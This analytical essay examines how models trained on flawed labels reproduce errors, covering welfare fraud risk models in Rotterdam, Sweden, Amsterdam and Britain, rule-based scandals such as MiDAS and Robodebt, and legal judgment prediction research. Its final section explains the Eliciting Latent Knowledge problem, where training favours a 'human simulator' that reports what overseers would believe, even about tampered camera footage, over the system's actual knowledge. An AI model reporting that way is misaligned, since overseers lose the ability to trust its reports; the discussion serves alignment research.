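Some of the model's inputs also recorded the caseworkers' habits. The model used 54 variables based on their subjective assessments. The system reduced a comment field to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on a score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model would use their notes.

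Rotterdam found in an internal evaluation that the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If this means that it found 50% more breaches, and random checks would have found breaches in 21% of people, as they did in the city's random sample, then about 315 of every 1,000 people chosen by the model would have had a breach, compared with 210 of every 1,000 chosen at random. The other 685 people chosen by the model would have gone through a check despite having no breach. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". She and the city can both be right, because a model can do somewhat better than chance among the people it scores highest and hardly any better among everyone else.

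Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent auditor, had already warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that a variable indicating low literacy could bias the model's results. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* criticises the training data for covering only people the city had re-examined, and suggests that data on all recipients would have been more correct. But the city had no findings for the other recipients, so it would have needed to check everyone or a random sample.

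Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. By September 2023 it had also paused work on a successor. The city's executive still denied that the city had wrongly branded anyone a fraudster. That denial is hard to reconcile with the training data, which labeled honest mistakes as "yes fraud".

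### Random checks of Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden pays parents who take time off work to look after a sick child. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine learning model to choose which applications for this benefit to investigate. The agency refused for three years to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet any substantial information about the model. The reporters got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not ensure equal treatment.

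The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether caseworkers had found a mistake in each application. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases give an estimate of how often each group makes mistakes, without relying on the model's selections.

| Comparison | Times as likely to be selected by the model | Times as likely to be selected, among people with no mistake | Mistakes found per person selected, as a ratio |
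|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than one and a half times as often. The sample contained about 590 women and 460 men. If about a fifth of applications contain a mistake, a sample of this size could miss a true difference of around five percentage points between their mistake rates.

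Investigators found mistakes slightly less often among the women the model selected than among the men, which suggests that the model overestimated women's risk. The model selected only about one in 200 of the 977,730 people who applied that year, and two groups with the same average risk can differ in how many very risky members they have. Selecting more women could therefore have been justified if they made up more of the riskiest applicants, but then investigators should have found mistakes at least about as often among the selected women as among the selected men.

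The case of people with a foreign background is less clear. Among the people the model selected, investigators found mistakes 1.2 times as often in those with a foreign background as in those with a Swedish background, so there was some basis for selecting them. Lighthouse Reports still considers the burden unfair, because this group's share of investigations was larger than its share of the mistakes in the random sample. This is a good objection if an agency should spread investigations in proportion to mistakes. But an agency that wants to find as many mistakes as possible would concentrate on the applicants most likely to have made one, even if they came disproportionately from one group. This defence works only if investigators looked equally hard at everyone. Applicants with the highest scores were sent to a special investigation for suspected intent, which may have uncovered mistakes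 that an ordinary check would have missed.

The Swedish data are good evidence that the model made errors, but they don't show why. Försäkringskassan refused to disclose its code, its inputs or whether it had trained its models on random samples. Biased labels could have caused the excess suspicion of women, but so could a poor choice of inputs or a training set that overrepresented some kinds of case.

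### Turning two wrong days into fraud

Försäkringskassan justified the model and the secrecy around it by pointing to fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year on this benefit, and that 800 million of this went to parents who cheated on purpose. The estimate came from a random sample of applications. Caseworkers identified which days the agency had paid incorrectly, but did not investigate whether the parents had intended to cheat.

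At least one day was wrong in 20.2% of the applications. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports, this rule classifies nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as intentionally wrong, while a cutoff of four days would classify just over 6% that way. Raising the cutoff to four days would therefore reduce the number of supposed frauds in every 1,000 applications from about 50 to about 12, even though the information about the parents would be the same.

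The number of wrong days measures the size of an error, not whether it was deliberate. Under the rule, a parent who misremembers a whole week has committed fraud, but one who deliberately claims a single day at home while working has not. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying an explanation would help people cheat.

Court records offer a rough comparison. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures show how much the amount of "fraud" depends on who decides, though they don't show that the remaining people were honest, since intent is hard to prove and the two years cover different cases. A model trained on the two-day rule would learn from far more fraud labels than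 one trained on convictions. Nobody outside the agency knows whether its model used a label resembling either one, because the agency applied the two-day rule in its published estimate and no one has shown that it also used the rule to train the model.

### The agency's defence and the model's withdrawal

Försäkringskassan did not dispute Lighthouse Reports' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the model flags them (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

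The model selects applicants for investigation, and a human investigator then decides whether the agency should pay. Even if investigators never made a mistake, women with faultless applications would still face an investigation more than 1.7 times as often as men with faultless applications.

The agency had a procedure for checking equal treatment. It first compared each group's share of the model's selections with its share of the random sample, and looked closer only if the first share was double the second, half of it, or more than 30 percentage points away. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. The closer look compared a group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found among them. Neither step used the rate of mistakes in the random sample, the figure that had exposed the problem. The model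 passed when the reporters applied the procedure to the 2017 data.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case for that reason on 18 November, without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

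The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules. It also said that employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. An employer's record that someone was at work is better evidence than a prediction from past investigations because it concerns the day in question, though it cannot show whether the child was ill. Further changes may follow, since a government inquiry has proposed that Försäkringskassan develop its use of data. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter's *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, the response of Sweden's human rights institute, welcomes the proposal but warns of discriminatory results.

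### Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" applications

Amsterdam set out to avoid these failures. It wanted a model that would help it investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Unlike Försäkringskassan, it gave Lighthouse Reports documents and code as soon as the journalists asked. It also ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

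The model, called Smart Check, took over from staff who had screened applications for possible mistakes and passed those they found to an investigator. It used 15 pieces of information, none of which explicitly stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. City staff had labeled the past cases in its training data "investigation worthy" or not. They were judging whether an application deserved a closer look, not whether the applicant qualified for welfare. The city admitted that the labeling was open to subjective interpretation.

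More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but in practice staff had flagged only about 7% of people, which makes the model's scores hard to interpret. If the training data contained too many investigation-worthy cases but was otherwise representative, the scores overstated the odds about thirteenfold, and a score of 0.56 meant a chance of only about 9% that staff would have flagged the person. In that case, the model would flag many applications that staff would have let through.

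Lighthouse Reports published results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. Here they are as numbers per 100 people.

| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled investigation worthy | 47 | 60 |
| Flagged by the model | 35 | 53 |
| Flagged, and the label agreed | 21 | 35 |
| Flagged, and the label disagreed | 14 | 18 |

Wrongful flags affected 18 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, compared with 14 of every 100 Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, with 14 of 35 flags wrong (40%), compared with 18 of 53 (34%) for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the number of wrongful flags per 100 people in each group. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, while the share of flags that prove correct mainly measures efficiency.

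Both comparisons rely on the labels being correct. Suppose staff had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, and 5 of the 35 flags recorded as correct were for applications with nothing wrong. Wrongful flags would then rise to 23 per 100 non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between the groups would grow from 4 to 9. A city that equalised the recorded figures would still treat non-Dutch applicants worse.

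To learn about its model's mistakes without relying only on the old labels, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked human experts to investigate the flagged ones again. The results had no consequences for the applicants. Because the experts reviewed only flagged applications, the exercise could not reveal problems in the others. The experts were also making the same kind of judgement as the original staff, and could have shared their habits.

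In this test, the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city's existing human process, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. Auditing the staff whose decisions supply the labels may therefore not reveal which way a model trained on those labels will be biased.

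### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by *reweighting* the training data, which changes how much each past case counts in training. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality who were labeled investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants without that label, and less weight to the rest. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label, counting each of them as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter gives both groups a total weight of 50. Equalizing the two totals for Western applicants as well removes the overall link between nationality and the label.

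The method would do this whether the link came from prejudiced staff or from real differences in the applications, because it adjusts the pattern in the labels without checking whether any label is correct.

On the earlier applications, reweighting made the rates of wrongful flags nearly equal for Western and non-Western applicants, but other gaps remained or grew. The system already flagged innocent full-time parents more often than other innocent applicants, and that difference increased. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

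The city then piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam had announced it for April to July. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias by nationality.

Nobody has established why. The weights came from past investigations that looked very different from the new applications, so a correction that worked on one group of people may have gone too far on another. Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot lasted only about three months. The city could not compare the model with its staff over the same period because the model had entirely replaced their screening.

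The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations, but the share of them that found an application worth investigating barely changed. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but would not have explained the new bias. Amsterdam decided in late November 2023 to shelve the project. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city followed emerging best practices but the system was still neither fair nor effective.

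The city could not fully reproduce its own results when it reran parts of the analysis. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely match the city's internal reports.

### Scandals caused by rules

Some of the best-known failures in automated welfare did not come from learning from past decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. The state demanded repayments of up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. Reviewers later examined more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS was by all appearances a simple set of rules that looked for discrepancies between data sources.

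One of those rules averaged a claimant's earnings over a quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $385 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If they had correctly reported no income for the last eight, MiDAS registered a discrepancy. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used, and recorded fraud if the claimant did not reply within ten days. No human took part. Incomplete data from the state's old computer system caused further errors.

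Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, made a similar mistake. It compared welfare payments with tax returns and spread people's income evenly over the year. A person who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including fortnights in which they had correctly claimed benefits. The scheme sent debt notices to about 526,000 people. The government ended it in November 2019 after a court challenge, and later promised refunds to more than 380,000 people.

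Neither system learned its errors from old verdicts, so more accurate training labels would not have helped. But other systems could learn such errors if they were trained on these systems' decisions. Anyone who trained a fraud model on Michigan's records from those two years, before the state reversed its findings, would have used labels that were false in the great majority of cases.

A system can also give risk scores to groups of people without any training. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a points table for finding students who might be receiving the wrong grant. It adds points for age to points for a combination of age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education. With a sum of 70, a student at a university of applied sciences falls into the "high risk" category, while a student in the lowest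 levels of vocational education falls into "very high risk" because a factor of 1.2 raises the score to 84. This difference comes from the formula itself, so correcting past fraud labels would not change it.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, a disproportionate number of them from ethnic minorities or on low incomes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Gilman reports that the risk system had machine learning elements meant to predict from past data what type of person was more likely to commit fraud. Critics objected to the system's use of income and Dutch citizenship.

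But the model only helped to choose which parents to investigate, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of its role remains unclear. Officials demanded repayments, withheld their reasons and made parents prove their innocence. A parliamentary inquiry criticised mistrust based on the assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The affair is therefore a poor example of harm caused by outcome-trained models alone, but a better one of how fraud records become unreliable, because the government could not show wrongful intent in 94% of the cases.

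### Models trained on past claims and refusals

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to screen people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The advance is a loan that applicants often need to pay bills in the weeks before their first regular payment. The Advances Model, which went live in May 2022, is the closest well-documented example of a welfare model that learned from earlier claims and now influences whether officials approve new ones. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together how it works from 51 freedom of information requests, only seven of which the department had answered in full.

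The department trained the model on past claims for advances, and says it uses information from past fraud cases to predict which new claims are likely to be fraudulent. The training labels therefore seem to be the department's own earlier findings. High-scoring applications go to a member of staff, who either approves the payment or asks for more information. Caseworkers also receive a random selection of applications that the model did not score as high risk, without knowing which ones these are. The random selection lets the department estimate how many problems the model misses, which Amsterdam's re-investigation could not do.

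An internal analysis from February 2024 found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. An earlier test had found some bias against older claimants, which the department considered natural because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. If so, the model may have learned a true fact about dishonest applications that counts against honest people over 25. Officials could check this by comparing the mistakes found among older and younger claimants in the random selection. The department has refused to release error rates for its analytical tools, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

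Lenders can often train models on who repaid rather than on their own approvals. They still don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, as in D'Amour's example of the small-loan company. For insurance claims and visas, public evidence seldom shows which labels a system was trained on. A recommendation to refuse a claim looks the same whether the system learned from past refusals, learned from later proof of fraud, or follows rules written by hand.

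Denmark's benefits agency reportedly had about 60 AI and machine learning models by 2019, according to Gilman. The city of Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases flagged by the agency's data unit further, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). If the agency trains its next models on the city's findings, it will have no labels for the other 87%.

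## Models trained on court judgments

Courts publish millions of judgments, each containing a description of a case and a decision. Researchers in *legal judgment prediction* train models to predict the decision from the description. Some of these models match the court's decision in more than 90% of cases. This score measures agreement with the court, and a model may achieve it by relying on the judgment's wording, one side's version of the facts or the judge's habits, without getting better at finding the right answer.

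Much of this work goes back to a study of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 judgments about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life, half of which found a violation. They trained a simple model that gives each short sequence of words a weight for or against a violation. The model matched the Court's decision in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

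Aletras and colleagues wanted to use the applications and briefs that the parties submit, but had no access to them. They used the published judgments as a "crude" substitute, and acknowledged that the Court writes its own account of the facts and may fit it to the outcome. They thought this risk was limited, because the Court usually takes its facts from national courts and the parties seldom dispute them. The labels were also selective, because the study could not include applications that the Court rejected or struck out. In 2015 the Court disposed of about 83,700 applications in this way and issued 891 judgments on the merits.

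*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) released a much larger data set of 2,676,075 criminal cases from Chinese courts. The input is the judgment's description of the facts, and the labels are the charge, the relevant articles of law and the prison term. A model can pick one of the data set's 202 charges without determining whether the defendant committed any crime.

The best of Xiao and colleagues' first models predicted the right charge in 97.6% of cases. But ten common charges made up 79% of the data. When the researchers gave every charge equal weight, the model identified, on average, only 21.4% of the cases in which a given charge applied.

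Researchers therefore often report *Macro-F1*, which gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. Suppose a model predicts that 50 workers will win their claims, 30 of them do win, and 40 workers win in all. Its *precision* for wins is 60% (30 of 50) and its *recall* is 75% (30 of 40). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67% here. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all possible outcomes.

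### Texts written after the decision

Judges write their judgments after deciding the case, to justify the decision. They may leave out facts that turned out not to matter, and their wording can reveal who won. France's Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, has an especially rigid style. Zambrano (2025) explains in *The Judge Variable* that the court introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal, and writes "alors que" when it overturns the lower court's ruling. Models trained on its judgments have scored 97% to 99%, and Zambrano suspects that they mostly detect cues like these.

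Such cues also allow a model to copy mistakes that it could not otherwise predict. Suppose an employment judge wrongly disbelieves an honest worker who became confused while giving evidence. Nothing in the papers filed before the hearing would point to that mistake. But the judgment will probably state that the worker failed to prove the claim, and a model that reads it will predict the loss. Random mistakes like this would tend to average out in training if the model saw only the earlier papers, but it can reproduce each one when it reads an account written to support the decision.

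*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measures how much revealing phrases help models predict decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes about matters such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. The study used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Workers won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest had other outcomes, such as an order to submit more evidence. The models' input was a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. A language model, instructed to leave out the outcome, had written the summaries from the judgments.

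The best model that the researchers could inspect used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in these texts. Another language model picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the model with and without those 200.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
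| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in testing | 60.9 |
| Neither training nor testing includes the 200 | 61.6 |

A model that always predicted a loss would score about 22. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 when given the same descriptions and summaries as the models. They did worse than a model that used only 200 phrases, but they had not first studied the 32,000 claims and outcomes used to train that model.

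The 200 phrases alone produce most of the full model's score, but the model loses less than one point without them, so the other 4,800 phrases evidently carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments remain usable for prediction if researchers check them for revealing language. The score of 61.6 supports this for the obvious giveaways, because it shows that the model's performance doesn't depend on them.

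The remaining text may still contain hints. A law professor and a PhD candidate classified 30 of the phrases without seeing the language model's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53%. Some revealing phrases therefore probably remain among the 4,800, and some harmless ones are probably among the 200. Deleting phrases also doesn't restore facts that the judge left out. The labels are still the tribunal's decisions, so the 61.6 measures how well the model predicts who won, not who should have won.

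Many judgments are public, so a large language model's original training data may include the judgment it is being tested on, or later commentary on it. The model could then also give the right answer by recalling the outcome instead of predicting it. Removing phrases from the test would not prevent this.

A more direct test uses documents written before the decision. The European Court of Human Rights sends some complaints to the government concerned, often years before judgment, with a summary of the facts and a list of questions. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues trained three kinds of model on these documents, then trained the same three on the facts sections of the final judgments in the same cases. The table gives the range of the models' Macro-F1 scores.

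| Year of the test cases | Facts from the final judgment | Document from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 78–86 | 64–67 |
| 2019 | 79–92 | 60–65 |
| 2020 | 56–62 | 57–61 |

The models did much worse with the early documents in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, the best of them matched the Court in 67% of cases, while predicting a violation every time would have matched it in 58%. The more advanced models beat the simplest one by more than ten points on the final judgments from 2019, but did no better than it on the early documents.

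This pattern held every year from 2016 to 2019, but not in 2020. That year, scores on the final judgments fell to the level of the forecasts. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a reason but didn't find one.

The gap may come from hints in the final judgments, but it may also come from evidence missing from the early documents. These summarise the applicant's complaint before the government has replied, so they leave out evidence that could properly have changed the Court's mind. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Text length doesn't explain the gap, since shortening the facts sections to match the early documents made little difference. The lower scores are the relevant ones for someone who wants a forecast before the judgment, because they have neither the hints nor the missing evidence.

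*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a public website that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from the early documents in a case and later shows whether it was right. Its accuracy has been around 70%. Most research in the field does something easier. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions.

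### Facts told by the prosecution

In criminal judgments, the description of the facts often follows the prosecution's account, and nearly all the labels are convictions. Suppose a court convicts 97 of 100 defendants whose charges are described in much the same way. As with the 100 identical welfare files, the model minimizes its loss by giving each defendant a score of 0.97, including the three whom the court acquitted. If a witness placed one of those three in another city, but the description of the charges doesn't mention it, the model cannot distinguish that defendant from the others.

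*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) examines how models treat defendants whom courts acquitted. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean trial judgments, comprising 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. Their main measure is the *false guilty rate*, the share of acquitted defendants for whom a model predicts a guilty verdict.

They first tested an existing method that *fine-tunes* (further trains) a language model on Chinese criminal cases. Its developers had added artificial acquittals, made by rewriting real cases so that the defendant would be innocent. The fine-tuned model had a false guilty rate of 9.3% on artificial cases of the same kind, but 82.9% on the real Korean acquittals. The model called only 49.9% of the convicted defendants guilty, so it did worse than random guessing.

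Jeong and Lee think the model had learned to recognise the artificial cases. In one of them, a man chokes his wife to stop her from killing herself, then locks the door in case somebody comes in and hurts her. Real acquittals seldom contain such strange excuses, so a model that relies on them will miss most innocent defendants. Switching from Chinese to Korean cases may also have lowered the model's performance.

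Fine-tuning on court outcomes can't fully explain the high false guilty rate, because the same language model had a rate of 84.5% without it. In that test, the model picked out the main facts, then answered whether the act met the definition of a crime, whether it was justified (by self-defence, for example) and whether the defendant was responsible. A model that treats the prosecution's account as true will usually answer against the defendant, whatever labels it was trained on.

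Jeong and Lee therefore added a defence lawyer, played by the same language model under different instructions. The model first answers each question as the judge, then looks for reasonable doubt as the lawyer, citing only facts in the text, and then reconsiders as the judge. In one case, a man held a knife attacker down by the neck until the police arrived, and the attacker died. The model at first found this excessive. The lawyer pointed out that the attacker had kept threatening to kill the man and that the man had called the police twice while holding him down, and the model changed its answer to self-defence.

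| Results on the Korean cases | Acquitted defendants called guilty | Convicted defendants called not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Chinese cases | 82.9% | 50.1% |
| No fine-tuning, no lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with lawyer | 16.7% | 31.3% |

With the lawyer, the model acquitted 404 of the 1,291 convicted defendants, compared with about 129 without the lawyer. The overall results still improved a great deal, but 62% of the defendants in this data set had been acquitted, far more than is normal in a criminal court.

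Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and convicts 970, and the model's error rates stay the same. Without the lawyer, the model would call 25 of the 30 acquitted defendants guilty and acquit 97 of the convicted ones. With the lawyer, it would call 5 of the acquitted defendants guilty and acquit 304 of the convicted ones, and its agreement with the court would fall from 88% to 69%. For each acquitted defendant the lawyer saved from a guilty verdict, the model would acquit about ten more defendants whom the court had convicted. That ratio is close to the one in the maxim that opens Jeong and Lee's paper, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

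The paper describes the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the threshold for conviction and makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". On one set of artificial cases, removing only the lawyer raised the false guilty rate from 23.2% to 38.8% but cut false acquittals from 21.6% to 2.0%, as a lower threshold would. On another set, removing it made both kinds of error more common, so the lawyer may sometimes also help the model tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The wording of the lawyer's instructions has a large effect on the error rate. With a milder lawyer, the false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 58.8% instead of 16.7%.

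These figures come from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the lawyer had the opposite effect on the Korean cases, raising the false guilty rate from 36.7% to 46.4% and reducing false acquittals from 45.1% to 19.1%. With GPT-4.1 mini, the false guilty rate hardly changed, falling from 59.7% to 58.5%. A court would need to test the particular model before assuming that adding a defence lawyer would protect defendants.

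Some of the errors were simple slips. Of Qwen's 404 false acquittals, 370 came at the first question, and in about 68% of those the model reasoned that the act met the definition of the crime but then answered "no". A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and so produce fewer false acquittals.

The false guilty rate measures how often a model labels defendants guilty when a court acquitted them. Many of those acquittals rested on a lack of proof, and labeling such a defendant guilty counts as an error even if the defendant committed the crime. The rate is useful if the model is meant to work under the criminal standard of proof, which gives defendants the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't show how often the model labels innocent people guilty.

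The Korean texts also come from judgments, so hindsight may have shaped them. One published example describes a defendant who grappled with another man "to restrain the victim while being assaulted". This is already the defence's version of events, which a prosecutor drafting the charge would probably have worded differently.

### Learning the judge's habits

When judges decide similar cases differently, a model can improve its accuracy by learning who the judge is. In an extreme example, two San Francisco immigration judges granted 97.1% and 4.8% of asylum claims. If they heard equal numbers of claims, a program that always predicted "granted" for the first judge and "denied" for the second would match about 96% of their decisions without any information about the applicants. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.5% of the variability in American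 asylum decisions to partisanship.

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) examined more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions to test whether machine learning can assess their fairness. One of the study's models reached an F1 score of 89.8%. According to Zambrano, the model relied more on the judge's identity and the hearing date than on the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution.

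Barale and colleagues then kept only the decisions of six judges, three who granted asylum unusually often and three who rarely or never did. The score rose to 93.8%. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the researchers had picked judges whose decisions were easy to predict. But the increase shows how a model can become more accurate without learning more about who is a refugee.

The strict judges among these six heard a disproportionate share of the claims by children and by LGBTQIA+ applicants. When the generous judges heard such claims, outcomes improved by 20% for children and 54% for LGBTQIA+ applicants. A model trained on all six judges' decisions could therefore learn to associate those applicants with refusal, partly because of which judges heard their claims. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two groups of judges may have heard claims of different strength.

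Judges may have considered the legal grounds even though those grounds had little influence on the model's predictions. An applicant's credibility is hard to record in a table, and a model will make little use of a poorly measured fact. The study also cautions that a difference in outcomes may have a legitimate cause and doesn't by itself establish unfairness.

Zambrano tested the influence of individual judges more directly, using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law forbids using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a pooled model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. The models predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both, from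 facts such as what each parent had asked for, any history of abuse and how close the parents lived to the school.

The best judge-specific model had an F1 score of 92.9%, compared with 82.6% for the best pooled model, although the pooled model was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings as any judge-specific model. Zambrano also reports that what a model learned from one judge's rulings did not transfer to other judges.

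The advantage was less consistent than the best scores suggest. In the first run with one common method, four of the 13 judge-specific models scored below the pooled one. Most of the test sets were small, with 62 to 165 rulings for individual judges, and many rulings concerned siblings in the same case. Each model was also tested on its own judge's cases, so some may have scored well because their cases were easier.

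The inputs also raise the earlier problem of hindsight. A language model extracted the facts from the judgments, including whether each parent was fit to raise the child and how involved they were. Zambrano thinks people could have known these facts beforehand, but parental fitness is often what the judge has to decide. If one judge calls a father unfit mainly when ruling against him, a model trained on that judge's rulings will easily predict them.

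Zambrano describes an earlier experiment on the European Court of Human Rights that supports the same conclusion without this weakness. A model that saw only the judges' surnames, and so no judge's account of the facts, predicted the outcome with 65% accuracy. The surnames may still reveal something about the case, such as which country it concerns, if certain judges usually hear cases from certain countries.

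Leaving the judge's name out of the data doesn't fully solve the problem. The date and place of a hearing can narrow down who the judge was, and the style of the judgment might too. Even if a model can't tell the judges apart, the average it learns depends on which judges sat during the years the data cover.

Custody law gives judges wide discretion, so two judges could lawfully make different arrangements for the same child. French law lists matters that a judge may consider, including the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but it doesn't rank them. A lawyer advising a parent on whether to appeal would have good reason to prefer the model of the particular judge. A court that wanted help deciding a case would get either a prediction based on the judge's own past decisions or an average of what other judges have done. Neither model has data on how the children fared afterwards.

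## Whether capable language models copy the errors in their labels

Rotterdam's decision trees had no information beyond the features and labels in their training data. A large language model learns from a great deal of other text before it is trained on verdicts. That text covers alibis, mistaken eyewitnesses and how long it takes to cross a city, so the model may be able to work out from a case file that a convicted man could not have committed the crime. Training it on verdicts may still teach it to answer "guilty" about such a man.

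### Reporting the facts or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each plan it could carry out. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering internally. Its developers then train an added part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers from people who watched the footage.

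Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts the system's own model of events into plain language. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. When people label every example correctly, both give the same answers and have the same loss. When a label is wrong, only the simulator matches it, so training favours the simulator.

In a court, the case file takes the place of the footage. Suppose a confident eyewitness identifies a man, but phone records and a bus timetable in the file make it very unlikely that he was there. The model's internal estimate of the probability that he is guilty is 10%, while juries convict in 80% of cases like his. Over 100 such cases, a translator that outputs 0.10 has an average log loss of 1.86, and a simulator that outputs 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.80, even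 though at least 70 of the 80 convictions are wrong if the internal estimate is right. The simulator would also score better on held-back verdicts.

Christiano and colleagues write that learning the translator in some sense requires labels with no systematic error. They nevertheless expect wrong labels to be an easier problem than the risk that training finds the simulator even when every label is right. A method that preferred the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few mistakes. If training the translator took 10,000 examples, for instance, the error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000. The estimated rate of false convictions among American death sentences is 4.1%, about 400 times as high.

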